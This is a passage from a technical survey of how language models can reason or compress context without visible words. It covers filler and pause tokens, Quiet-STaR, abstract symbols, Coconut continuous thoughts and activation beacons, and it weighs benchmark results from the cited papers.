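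In a further test on single-fact questions, the researchers replaced the keys and values at the dots with those from a question about a different fact. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. This is good evidence that the model reads results from the dots.

Brauer and colleagues also got a large gain on a task that looks like a chain. The models had to solve small systems of equations by finding x, multiplying it, using the result to find y, and multiplying again. Fillers raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. The theory allows this, because a chain of four steps can fit inside a single forward pass. The intermediate results appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as they did without fillers, but were spread over more positions.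 When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. The fillers seem to have made the usual single pass more reliable without adding steps to it.

Some of the benefit may come from fillers shifting how the model spreads its attention, or changing the positions of later tokens, rather than from computation at the fillers. In one experiment, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the fillers from attending to any earlier tokens, so the fillers could not have processed the question. Qwen3-235B still got better at multiplication.

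Nobody has shown how to deliberately give a finished model the ability to benefit from filler tokens. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning and with worked examples, and neither gave it a lasting benefit from fillers. This matches the weak results Goyal and colleagues had with pauses at fine-tuning. It is still unclear why some frontier models gained the ability, apparently without being trained for it.

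### Hidden thoughts after every word

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) goes back to reasoning in words but hides them. The model writes a short thought after every token of a text, between two learned markers. A small added network then mixes two predictions of what comes next, one made with the thought and one without it. This lets the model ignore the thoughts early in training, when they are mostly useless.

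The training signal comes from ordinary web text, so nobody has to supply questions and answers. At each position the model writes several thoughts, and training checks how probable each one makes the words that actually follow:

reward = log p(following words, given this thought) − log(average p over all the thoughts)

Suppose the true continuation gets a probability of 0.30 after one thought and 0.10 after another. The average is 0.20, so with natural logarithms the rewards are 0.41 and −0.69. Training makes the first thought more likely. Zelikman and colleagues found that training was more stable when they dropped negative rewards, so the second thought isn't penalized. They also scored several following tokens at once, because a useful thought often helps predict the meaning of what comes next more than the exact next word.

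Quiet-STaR trained Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to generate thoughts before predicting the next word, using math-heavy web pages. Without training on the test tasks, the model improved its accuracy when answering directly from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on GSM8k and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on CommonsenseQA. Longer thoughts helped more. Training on general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1 and 42.6 percent. The thoughts made little difference for most words, which are easy to predict, and helped mainly with difficult ones, such as the name of the theorem that a proof needs next.

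Hidden thoughts take a lot of computation. With 12-token thoughts, a 100-token answer requires 1,200 hidden tokens, plus the markers. Writing the reasoning out once, where it is needed, works far better. Zelikman and colleagues tested written reasoning on 128 GSM8K problems, taking the most common of eight answers to each. It scored 40.6 percent without hidden thoughts and 47.7 percent with them, so the two can work together, but the sample was small.

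*Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tries to remove the extra computation that hidden thoughts require. It trains a Quiet-STaR model in stages, then uses reinforcement learning to return it to ordinary next-token prediction without hidden thoughts.

### Reasoning in an invented vocabulary

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, kept the idea of reasoning before the answer but replaced the words with 64 new symbols. Their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, lets a model write up to 128 of these symbols and then answer in normal language. The symbols mean nothing at first, so training has to give them a use:

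1. The model trains on sequences made up of a question, written reasoning, abstract symbols and an answer. The symbols can read the written reasoning, but the answer can read only the question and the symbols. Anything useful in the reasoning has to reach the answer through the positions of the symbols.
2. Software takes the written reasoning away. The model produces symbols from the question alone and trains on those, together with the correct answer.
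3. After three rounds of these two steps, reinforcement learning rewards the symbol sequences that lead to good answers. It compares each attempt with the others in its group, as DeepSeek did for R1.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The figures are scores, with the average number of tokens per answer in brackets:

| Test | Before training | Trained to reason in words | Trained to reason in symbols |
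|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 82.4 (1,205) | 92.6 (1,671) | 90.8 (144) |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 51.1 (527) | 58.1 (735) | 58.8 (171) |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 44.9 (767) | 51.5 (1,382) | 50.5 (174) |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 23.3 (3,981) | 25.6 (9,343) | 24.4 (3,438) |

On MATH-500, the symbols cut the number of tokens by a factor of 11.6 and reduced accuracy by less than two points. Their order matters, since shuffling them lowered the score by about eight points.

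The mathematics results are less impressive than they look. On AIME 2025, at most 128 of the 3,438 tokens can be abstract symbols, so the model must have written more than 3,300 tokens of ordinary text after them, and it probably still did most of its reasoning in words. The three AIME scores also differ by at most 2.3 points, which is less than one problem out of thirty.

Ramji and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with 128 pause tokens, and it scored 78.6 percent on MATH-500 while writing only about 14 tokens per answer. Either a small model can solve most of these problems without writing out its reasoning, or it has seen many of the answers before. Greenblatt found signs of memorisation in Opus 4.5, which could immediately answer 80 to 90 percent of problems from MATH, the source of MATH-500, regardless of difficulty. If Qwen3-8B has memorised answers too, its score is weak evidence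 of how much reasoning fits into the symbols. The HotpotQA and GPQA-Diamond results are better evidence for the method.

Ramji and colleagues compare the pause result with the original model's score of 82.4 percent, which it achieved while writing about 1,200 tokens of reasoning per problem. They take the lower score with pauses as confirmation that pauses fail without pretraining. A fairer comparison would be with the same model answering at once without pauses.

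### Are these tokens a new building block?

Pauses and fillers add positions to the text, which the usual layers process like any others. They open no new path for information, so an ordinary transformer can use them without a change to its architecture. This is why Greenblatt could test them just by changing a prompt.

The best argument for treating wordless tokens as something new is that they change what a model can do, not only how much computation it uses. The four-layer network of Pfau and colleagues could not learn the longer 3SUM puzzles without dots, however long it trained. Goyal and colleagues argue that getting the same gains from extra layers or attention heads instead of pauses would take many more parameters and more computation. But wordless tokens help only with problems that a fixed number of layers can solve, and the benefit doesn't seem to grow as models improve. Greenblatt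 estimates that once a model can make good use of fillers or repeated copies of the problem, either one lets it solve problems about 1.3 times as long without written reasoning. That equals roughly five months of progress at the pace Ward and colleagues measured for such problems. By contrast, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing with computation.

Hidden thoughts and abstract symbols lengthen the computation, but they use the same loop as a written chain of thought. Quiet-STaR makes this loop take much more compute and Abstract Chain-of-Thought makes it take less, but neither gives the model a kind of computation that written reasoning lacks.

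The loop also carries very little information. Choosing one of 64 symbols passes at most 6 bits back to the bottom of the stack, and choosing one of 50,000 ordinary tokens passes at most about 16. The model makes that choice from a hidden state of thousands of numbers, and almost all of the information in it stays at the top of the stack. A method called Coconut avoids this by feeding the hidden state itself back in.

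## Continuous thoughts: feeding hidden states back

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips the choice of a token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, had a language model take its last hidden state as its next input:

z_t = h_(t−1)

Here h_(t−1) is the top layer's output at one position, and z_t is the bottom layer's input at the next. Hidden states and embeddings have the same length, so the model needs no extra layers. A marker after the question switches the model into continuous thought, and another switches it back to text. It writes no words in between, so people can't read its reasoning there. Hao and colleagues tried a small classifier that decides when to stop, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well.

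In the digit sum that starts from 23, the model could work out 28 in one pass and send it to the next as part of a vector, without writing "28". Ten continuous thoughts give a 32-layer model the same 320 layers in sequence as ten written totals, but the two methods differ in how much information each pass can send to the next.

### Replacing written steps in stages

A model trained on text has never seen its own hidden states as inputs. Hao and colleagues therefore began with ordinary written reasoning and replaced it from the front, one step per stage. For a digit sum with three steps, the training examples would look like this:

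| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28, 38, 49, answer: 49 |
| 1 | thought, 38, 49, answer: 49 |
| 2 | thought, thought, 49, answer: 49 |
| 3 | thought, thought, thought, answer: 49 |

Training scores only the text that remains after the thoughts. In stage 1, the error on 38 flows back through the thought and adjusts the forward pass that produced it. The thought can be any vector that makes the remaining text easier to predict, so it need not represent 28.

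The stages were essential. When Hao and colleagues skipped to the last one, the model scored 14.4 percent on the GSM8k school mathematics problems, slightly less than a model that answered immediately.

### How much one vector can carry

GPT-2, the model used in most of these experiments, has vectors of 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one vector holds 12,288 bits, nearly 800 times the roughly 16 bits a written token can carry.

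Much of that capacity is unusable because a layer responds almost identically to vectors that differ only slightly. The model also has to learn to write information into the vector and read it out. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) found that the influence of continuous thoughts on the answer was often concentrated in a small part of the vector.

A written chain of thought also carries forward more information than the comparison suggests. Attention lets each layer read the keys and values that the same layer computed at earlier positions, so the model can reuse much of its earlier work without passing it through the written token. The token is a bottleneck only when lower layers next need a result that upper layers computed. A written chain can also use several tokens for one result, as it would for a twenty-digit total.

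### Keeping several routes open

A vector can also hold several possibilities at once. Suppose one-way links lead from A to B and C, from B to D, from C to E, from D to F, and from E to G. A separate link leads from J to K. Does A lead to G or to K?

In a written chain that follows one route, the model has to choose B or C first, before working out where either leads. If it chooses B, it reaches a dead end after D and F. It then has to go back and write C, E and G, which makes six places instead of three. A model that doesn't go back may invent a link or give the wrong answer, and Hao and colleagues saw GPT-2 do both.

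A continuous thought doesn't have to choose:

| After | Places in the vector |
|---|---|
| 1 thought | A, B, C |
| 2 thoughts | A, B, C, D, E |
| 3 thoughts | A, B, C, D, E, F, G |

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proved that a two-layer transformer can search in this way. Each place has its own vector of length one, at right angles to all the others, and a thought is the sum of the vectors for the places reached so far, rescaled to length one. The first layer collects the start and end of each link at one position. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link whose start it contains and adds the ends. After three thoughts, each of the seven places reached has a weight of 1/√7, or about 0.38. Comparing the thought with the two candidates gives 0.38 for G and 0 for K.

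The number of thoughts grows with the length of the longest route in the network. For written steps, the best method known is still Merrill and Sabharwal's, which takes on the order of n² steps. But a written chain could also list every place it reaches instead of following one route.

Zhu and colleagues' construction needs a very large vector because it assumes that the tokens' directions are all at right angles to each other. A vector of 768 numbers has room for at most 768 such directions. The construction uses three blocks of numbers, each with at least one number per token, plus some numbers for positions. With 50,000 tokens, the vector would need more than 150,000 numbers. Real models use directions that overlap slightly, so the possibilities in one vector start to interfere as their number grows.

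### Fewer steps, but no dice

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) generalised the comparison to any calculation that can be drawn as a network of operations. A written chain of thought can do the calculation in a number of steps proportional to the number of operations. Continuous thoughts need only as many steps as the longest sequence of operations that depend on each other, because one vector can hold many results at once. For example, a formula that combines 64 numbers in pairs has 63 operations, but its longest such sequence is six. The digit sum's ten steps must be done in order, so continuous thoughts save no steps there.

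The formal result uses the classes TCᵏ, which are like TC⁰ except that the depth of the circuit may grow as (log n)ᵏ:

continuous thoughts, (log n)ᵏ steps = TCᵏ

written thoughts, (log n)ᵏ steps ⊆ TCᵏ⁻¹

If these classes differ, as most complexity theorists expect, continuous thoughts can solve some problems in fewer steps than written chains. To get this result, Xu and Sato let the vector's width grow up to polynomially with the input length, and they allow a different model for each length. The advantage is only in the number of steps, since written chains can already solve every problem in P if given polynomially many.

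Written chains have an advantage on problems where randomness helps. For example, a written chain can estimate how many solutions a logical formula has by trying random candidates, because software picks each token partly at random. Coconut's thoughts are fully determined by the question. Xu and Sato prove, under a plausible assumption, that written chains can estimate some counts that continuous thoughts cannot. Adding random noise to the vectors might remove this limit, so the limit seems to come from Coconut's design more than from continuous thoughts in general.

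Their experiments are less relevant to Coconut than their theorems because they found Coconut harder to train and tested looped transformers instead. Looped transformers run the same layers repeatedly on the whole text. On arithmetic expressions, they reached 99.4 percent accuracy with four loops, while written reasoning reached 82.5 percent with 64 steps.

### What Coconut gained

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on three tasks. GSM8k is the only one with realistic questions. ProntoQA asks whether a statement follows from rules about made-up categories, such as "Each yumpus is a lorpus". ProsQA, which they designed themselves, is closer to the search from A to G, with an average of 23 categories and 36 links per question. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the number of generated tokens, including thoughts, in brackets:

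| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 16.5 (2) | 93.8 (3) | 76.7 (8) |
| Written reasoning | 42.9 (25) | 98.8 (93) | 77.5 (49) |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8) | 99.8 (9) | 97.0 (14) |
| Same stages, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 (2) | 100.0 (3) | 96.6 (8) |
| Same stages, no thoughts | 21.6 (2) | 99.9 (3) | 95.5 (8) |

Coconut scored almost nine points lower than written reasoning on GSM8k, though it took about a third of the time. It did far better on ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues attributed to search. They had the model switch to words after one or two continuous thoughts and measured how likely it was to name each category first. In one example, "lempus" led after one thought with a probability of 0.33. After two, "rorpus" led with 0.87, though it lies on a different branch that the model could not have reached if it had committed to "lempus".

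The last two rows of the table cast doubt on this explanation. With the same staged training, GPT-2 reached 95.5 percent on ProsQA without any thoughts. Nearly all the improvement must come from the training, which apparently taught the model to find the answer in a single pass.

On GSM8k, by contrast, the staged training alone raised accuracy by about 5 points over answering immediately. Pause tokens added another 2.5 points, and feeding the hidden state back added 10 more. The last gain is the paper's best evidence that the feedback itself helps.

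### Reasoning or filler?

Aswal and colleagues repeated the comparison and then removed the thoughts from the trained models. Coconut's accuracy fell only from 98.0 to 97.8 percent on ProsQA, but from 35.7 to 7.7 percent on GSM8k. They also found the same apparent search pattern in the model with pause tokens, which did not feed hidden states back. The pattern Hao and colleagues observed is therefore poor evidence that Coconut uses its thoughts to search.

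The collapse on GSM8k could happen simply because the model is missing an input it always had in training, so it doesn't by itself prove that the thoughts contain reasoning. A Coconut variant whose training mixed the stages scored 39.1 percent on GSM8k without its thoughts and 30.8 percent with them. But another test suggests that standard Coconut does use its thoughts on GSM8k. Aswal and colleagues ran the model on a different question and replaced its internal states at the thought positions with those from the original question. This moved the output back towards the original answer more than replacing the states at the question's own positions did.

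*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) tested four models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on ProsQA. None lost more than one point when run without its continuous thoughts. The final answer was already the most likely category before the first thought, so there was nothing left to search for.

They got the opposite result with small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task with only 40 different tokens. A two-layer model scored 94.5 percent with its thoughts and 13.8 percent without them, and its thoughts did show several candidates at once. Widening the vector helped much more than adding layers, as expected if the candidates have to share its space. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that a two-layer model with continuous thoughts beat a 12-layer model with written steps on a similar task. Models can therefore learn to search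 within a single vector, but pretrained models usually use a shortcut instead if they can find one.

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), Zhang, Tang and colleagues swapped reasoning between questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Swapping written reasoning cut the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 62.8 to 43.4 percent, while swapping continuous thoughts left it at 61 percent. The continuous thoughts contributed almost nothing, but this is a weak test of what they could contribute, because the models had learned to use them on ProntoQA and many MMLU questions require a fact more than a chain of steps.

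Together, these tests suggest that continuous thoughts carry useful results when the model has no easier way to get the answer. A pretrained model does have an easier way on ProsQA, the task where Coconut looked best.

### Why training is hard

An ordinary model can train on a long written solution in one forward pass because the text already contains every token it should read. A continuous thought doesn't exist until the model has computed it, so Coconut needs n + 1 passes to train on n thoughts. The KV cache avoids repeated work, but the passes still have to run one after another. A chain as long as those of current reasoning models, with thousands of steps, would need thousands of passes for every training example.

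The reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1 is also hard to apply to Coconut, because it compares different solutions to the same problem and Coconut produces the same thoughts each time. But Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report that later work trained continuous thoughts with reinforcement learning and roughly matched written reasoning on mathematics tests.

The other difficulty is that hidden states are not the kind of input the bottom layer learned to read. The top layer produces vectors for predicting the next token, while the bottom layer expects embeddings. Many small models use one shared table for both purposes, which keeps the two kinds of vector fairly similar. Larger models often have separate tables. Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, trained Llama models on GSM8k and averaged their accuracy over four sets of word problems:

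| Method | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 29.9 | 50.5 | 61.7 |
| Coconut | 25.2 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Mixture of likely words | 26.4 | 44.5 | 66.0 |
| Latent Thoughts Tuning | 36.4 | 52.4 | 68.8 |

Coconut got worse as the model grew from 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the 8B model, which has separate tables, the thoughts for different questions became almost identical after two steps, so they could carry little information about any particular question.

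Latent Thoughts Tuning pulls the hidden state back towards the embeddings:

z = α h + (1 − α) e

Here e is the average of the embeddings of likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and α sets the balance between e and the hidden state. If the model gives 28 a probability of 0.7 and 38 a probability of 0.3, then e is 0.7 times the embedding of 28 plus 0.3 times that of 38. In training, the model first learns written reasoning, then learns to insert a thought wherever it is unsure of the next token, and finally switches from plain hidden states to the mixture for those thoughts. It writes the rest of its reasoning in words.

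Without the mixture, the 8B model's average fell from 68.8 to 45.3 percent. It reached 61.6 percent with pause tokens, so a badly formed thought is evidently worse than an empty one. The hidden state's contribution at this size is less clear, because the mixture of likely words alone reached 66.0 percent. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that in another large model, QwQ-32B, such a mixture is almost always nearly identical to the single most likely word. At 1B and 3B, combining the hidden state with the mixture worked clearly better than using either alone.

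Another way to avoid sequential training is to produce all the vectors at once. In *Deliberation in Latent Space via Differentiable Cache Augmentation*, Liu, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2024) left Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, unchanged and trained a second copy of it as a coprocessor. The coprocessor reads the KV cache, computes up to 64 vectors in one parallel pass and adds them to the cache before the original model answers. This raised GSM8k accuracy from 21.4 to 31.4 percent without training specifically on mathematics problems. With 32 vectors, accuracy was 26.8 percent, compared with 22.4 for pause tokens. Unlike pause tokens, the vectors depend on the question, but they don't build on one another, so any number of them gives the model only about one extra run through the stack.

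### Short solutions and long ones

Most of these experiments use very short reasoning. Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, tested what happens as it gets longer. They compared two ways of using written solutions in training. CODI, a successor to Coconut, generates its thoughts one after another and learns to match the internal state that a model with written reasoning has just before it answers. Their own method, C-MTP, defines each thought as the average embedding of a few consecutive tokens from the written solution. These averages are known in advance, so training can run in parallel. The table shows accuracy for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, on GSM8k in the first three rows and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, in the last:

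| Solutions used in training | Written | CODI | C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare equations, about 27 tokens | 61.9 | 53.0 | 53.3 |
| Short sentences, about 70 tokens | 53.7 | 47.8 | 43.5 |
| A model's own solutions, about 174 tokens | 44.0 | 28.4 | 35.2 |
| A model's own solutions to MATH, about 350 tokens | 23.8 | 9.9 | 7.4 |

On MATH, even the better method lost almost 60 percent of the accuracy of written reasoning. Giving CODI 20 thoughts instead of 10 made it slightly worse. C-MTP failed differently, getting single digits or signs wrong and then building on the mistake. C-MTP also feeds back averages of word embeddings instead of the hidden states that make Coconut distinctive.

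These are small models trained on worked solutions without reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these figures how a large model would do. But they show that the near-equal results on short equations are weak evidence about the long reasoning behind recent progress in mathematics and programming.

### A new path without a growing advantage

Among the additions to the transformer, Coconut has the strongest claim to being a new building block, because it opens the "down" path that ordinary transformers lack. But it is much less certain that ordinary transformers can't do the same work. The best evidence that they can't comes from the small models trained from scratch, which searched in a few steps with very few layers. On mathematics, however, written reasoning was usually more accurate, and Ramji and colleagues argue that discrete symbols can shorten reasoning just as much.

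Coconut's gain over immediate answers shrank in larger models, unlike the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. On GSM8k, the gain was 17.6 points for GPT-2, 5.7 for Llama 3.2-3B and 1.4 for Llama 3-8B. The Llama models used one thought per written step and GPT-2 used two, so the results aren't directly comparable. Hao and colleagues suspect that long training on text makes it harder for larger models to switch to continuous thoughts, and they think that consistently beating written reasoning will probably require pretraining with continuous thoughts. A fair test would therefore run into the trade-off between depth and parallel training that Merrill and Sabharwal predicted.

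## Activation beacons: compressing what the model has read

Thought tokens give a model more computation before it answers. Activation beacons address a different limit, the size of the KV cache, which grows with every token the model reads. A beacon is a special token that stands in for a longer stretch of text. Once the model has computed the beacon's keys and values, software can delete the keys and values for the text it covers.

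Zhang, Liu and colleagues introduced beacons in *Soaring from 4K to 400K* (2024) so that Llama-2-7B, a Meta model limited to 4,096 tokens, could read far longer texts. They later revised the paper and renamed it *Long Context Compression with Activation Beacon*.

### Eight tokens into one

Take a text of 32,768 tokens and let each beacon stand for eight of them, a compression ratio of 8. The model works through the text in chunks, here of 1,024 tokens:

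1. Software inserts a beacon after every eighth token, which makes 128 beacons per chunk.
2. All 1,152 tokens go through the layers together. In each layer, a beacon's query gathers information from the tokens before it in the chunk and from the beacons of earlier chunks. The layer computes a key and a value for the beacon, as it does for any token.
3. Software keeps the keys and values of the 128 beacons and deletes those of the 1,024 ordinary tokens.
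4. The tokens of the next chunk attend to the saved beacons and to each other.

After 32 chunks the cache has 4,096 entries instead of 32,768. In the old 7-billion-parameter design from the first section, where each entry takes 524,288 bytes, this shrinks the cache from 17.2 GB to 2.1 GB. Each layer also makes about 5.7 times fewer comparisons between queries and keys, but the feed-forward networks process an eighth more positions.

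It matters which tokens a beacon can read. In the first version of the method all the beacons stood at the end of the chunk, and Zhang and colleagues tried three patterns of attention. They scored each one on questions about single documents:

| What each beacon can read | Score |
|---|---|
| Only its own piece of the chunk | 21.3 |
| The whole chunk | 25.6 |
| One more piece than the beacon before it | 27.1 |

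The later version spreads the beacons through the text. This produces the staggered pattern without a special rule, because a token in a language model can attend only to what comes before it.

Beacons need some weights of their own. In every layer of the first version, they have separate matrices for queries, keys and values, and a separate output matrix, which processes the result of attention. For Llama-2-7B, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this adds up to:

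4 × 4,096² × 32 ≈ 2.1 billion parameters

That is almost a third the size of the original model. Zhang and colleagues trained only the new weights, so the model behaved exactly as before on short texts.

The model trains on ordinary next-token prediction. When it predicts a word badly, the error flows back through the beacons of earlier chunks, so they learn to keep whatever helps predict later text. The compression ratio changes at random from one chunk to the next, between 2 and 128 in the first version and between 2 and 32 in the later one, so one set of weights works at many ratios. Training with less variation lowered the score on the same document questions, to 17.9 with a fixed ratio of 4 and to 22.8 when the ratio changed only between texts.

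### From longer texts to smaller caches

The paper's first title gave a context length of 400,000 tokens, a hundred times the original limit. With 1,024 tokens of current text, a window of 4,096 has room for 3,072 beacons. At the highest compression ratio, each beacon stands for 128 tokens, so together they cover 3,072 × 128 = 393,216 tokens, which roughly explains the figure in the title. The model numbers positions only within this window, so it never uses a position outside the range it was originally trained on.

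The evidence that the model made good use of such long texts was thin, and consisted mostly of perplexity scores, where lower is better. At 100,000 tokens, perplexity on books was 8.68 with beacons and 9.32 with StreamingLLM, a method that keeps only the very first tokens and the latest ones. On computer code, the scores were 2.55 and 2.56. If a model can discard most of a text and still predict the next word almost as well, low perplexity is weak evidence that it remembers the text.

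LongBench, a set of tasks on long documents, is a better test. These are results from the first version, all for models based on Llama-2-7B:

| Model | One document | Several documents | Summaries | Learning from examples | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 4,096 tokens | 24.9 | 22.6 | 24.7 | 60.0 | 48.1 |
| LongChat-32K, uncompressed | 31.6 | 23.5 | 26.7 | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| LongAlpaca-16K, uncompressed | 28.7 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 63.7 | 56.0 |
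| AutoCompressor-6K, compressed | 13.2 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 15.7 | 23.6 |
| Activation Beacon, compressed | 27.1 | 28.3 | 25.2 | 60.7 | 57.8 |

Beacons helped most with questions about several documents and with code. They did worse than LongChat on questions about a single document, but part of LongChat's lead came from its fine-tuning rather than from seeing more text. When Zhang and colleagues cut LongChat's input to 4,096 tokens, it still scored 28.1, against 24.9 for the original Llama.

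In the later version, beacons score 34.9 on single-document questions, up from 27.1 in the first version. A fine-tuned model without compression scores 34.8. Training data probably explains much of the rise. The later version trains on texts of up to 20,480 tokens instead of 8,192, and its data include 16,000 long question-answering examples written with the help of GPT-3.5. Adding long instruction examples had already raised the first version's score from 24.0 to 27.1. But better data can't explain why the compressed model matches an uncompressed one that was also fine-tuned, so compression seems to lower scores very little, if at all, on this kind of question.

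The claim also changed between versions, from reading texts that the model otherwise could not read at all to reading them with less memory.

The first version already saved a lot of memory. At 32,000 tokens, LongChat needed 58.4 GB in total and the model with beacons needed 20.4 GB, a figure that did not grow at 100,000 tokens. But the model with beacons was no faster, despite making fewer comparisons. A forward pass over 32,000 tokens took 0.47 seconds with beacons and 0.46 without. The model had to process its chunks one after another, and its unusual attention pattern ruled out FlashAttention-2, a fast implementation of attention that LongChat could use. The later version reports speed gains.

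### Gist tokens, AutoCompressors and ICAE

Beacons belong to a family of methods that store text in a few special tokens. Jesse Mu, Xiang Lisa Li and Noah Goodman introduced gist tokens in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023), to avoid processing the same instruction again and again. They put the gist tokens between the instruction and the rest of the input, and blocked everything after the gist tokens from attending to the instruction itself. Whatever the model needed from the instruction had to pass through them. (Ramji and colleagues used the same trick to fill their abstract symbols with meaning, and they group gist tokens with pauses and fillers.)

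| Method | What it compresses | What later tokens receive |
|---|---|---|
| Gist tokens | A prompt, all at once | Keys and values of the gist tokens |
| ICAE (in-context autoencoder) | A passage, all at once | Final hidden states, as input vectors |
| AutoCompressors | A long text, segment by segment | Final hidden states, as input vectors |
| Activation Beacon | A long text, chunk by chunk | Keys and values of the beacons |

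The original gisting method used a fixed number of gist tokens, so it compressed longer prompts more heavily. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025) keeps the compression ratio constant instead, so the number of gist tokens grows with the prompt, as the number of beacons does.

A more important difference is what the model passes on. In the old 7-billion-parameter design, a final hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, while one token's keys and values contain 262,144 across all layers. The larger record should preserve much more of the text.

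Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention*, tested this by training the main designs on the same 3 billion tokens, starting from Llama-3.1-8B. This is a fairer comparison than LongBench scores for models that different groups trained in different ways. At a ratio of 4 they got these averages over seven kinds of long-context task:

| Design | Average score |
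|---|---|
| Special tokens at the end, hidden states passed on (like AutoCompressors) | 29.3 |
| Special tokens at the end, keys and values passed on | 30.9 |
| Special tokens spread through the text, keys and values passed on (like Activation Beacon) | about 46 |
| No compression | 55.6 |

Passing on keys and values gained less than two points, while spreading the special tokens through the text gained about 15. A special token at the end of a segment has to select what to store from 2,000 others, and the special tokens there apparently don't each store a different part of the text. Designs with all the special tokens at the end scored almost as badly at a compression ratio of 4 as at 32, even though the lower ratio gave them eight times as many special tokens.

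### Details that nobody knew would matter

A beacon has to summarise its stretch of text before the model has seen the question. If a user gives a model a long contract and then asks for the third digit of an account number, the beacon near that number must already have stored that digit, along with every other detail the user might have asked about. Gist tokens had this problem even with short prompts. In one example, the prompt listed categories for news stories, and the model working from gist tokens answered "Culture" instead of "Arts & Culture".

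Deng and colleagues measured how serious this is. These are their results for the beacon-like design at different ratios:

| Task | No compression | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from retrieved documents | 61.8 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 55.4 | 53.1 |
| Questions about long documents | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 37.6 |
| Learning from many examples | 62.3 | 70.6 | 68.1 | 49.3 | 36.4 |
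| Summaries | 23.8 | 21.0 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| Code | 66.1 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| Ranking documents by relevance | 39.9 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 3.1 |
| Exact recall of artificial facts | 93.9 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 13.8 | 11.9 |

Models can still answer questions about a document's main subject after heavy compression, but their exact recall score falls by more than half at even the mildest ratio. The extra training does not explain the drop, since an uncompressed model with the same training still scored 91.0. Zhicheng Dou, a co-author of the study, also worked on Activation Beacon, so this is not an independent check, but it is unlikely to be biased against beacons.

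The table also shows why the LongBench scores made the method look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues reported results only for the benchmark's five categories of real-world tasks. Four of these closely resemble tasks that compression barely harms at low ratios, and none tests recall alone.

As compression increases, the model first loses surprising details, which it can't guess from the rest of the text. Deng and colleagues hid a word or a number in a set of documents and later asked the model for it. At a compression ratio of 8, the model recalled hidden words 50.7 percent of the time if they fitted the subject of the text and 35.8 percent if they didn't. At a ratio of 4, whether the words fitted made no difference. When asked to repeat 32-digit identifiers, the model often began correctly and went wrong partway through.

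Lack of room in the beacon can't be the whole explanation. Eight tokens of text contain at most about 128 bits of information, and the keys and values of one beacon in the old 7-billion-parameter design take up 4.2 million bits. Yet when Deng and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct the text from the compressed tokens, it got only 77 percent of the words right at a ratio of 4 and 40 percent at a ratio of 8. The model hasn't learned to store the details, or hasn't learned to store them in a form that it can read back.

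This is perhaps unsurprising, because training rewards only the prediction of later words, and few later words depend on an account number. Adding a training task that required reconstructing the original text from the compressed tokens improved the results. *UniGist* (2025) attributes most of the problem to training chunk by chunk. In natural texts such as textbooks, most tokens attend little to anything outside their own chunk, so the model gets little practice at reading compressed text. Both papers found that predictions are worst just after the start of a new chunk, where nearly everything the model can read is compressed.

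Compression does more harm to written reasoning, because a model's own chain of thought also passes through the cache. On GSM8K, where a solution takes a few dozen tokens, compression did not reduce accuracy, which was 52.2 percent at a ratio of 4 and 51.2 percent without compression. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks whose solutions often take several hundred tokens, accuracy fell from 64.8 to 59.2 percent. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to small errors that accumulate when a solution spans several segments. Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens, and one wrong digit in an early total can make all the later steps wrong.

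### Choosing after the question

The alternative, sparse attention, keeps more of the text in the cache and uses only the few entries each new token needs. The model selects these entries after it has read the question, so nobody has to guess beforehand which details will matter. Sparse attention also reduces the computation for each new token, but it doesn't save memory by itself.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines sparse attention with compression. Its two models, which read up to a million tokens, have no beacon tokens. In each layer they merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens directly, by a weighted sum:

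entry = Σ_j s_j ⊙ c_j

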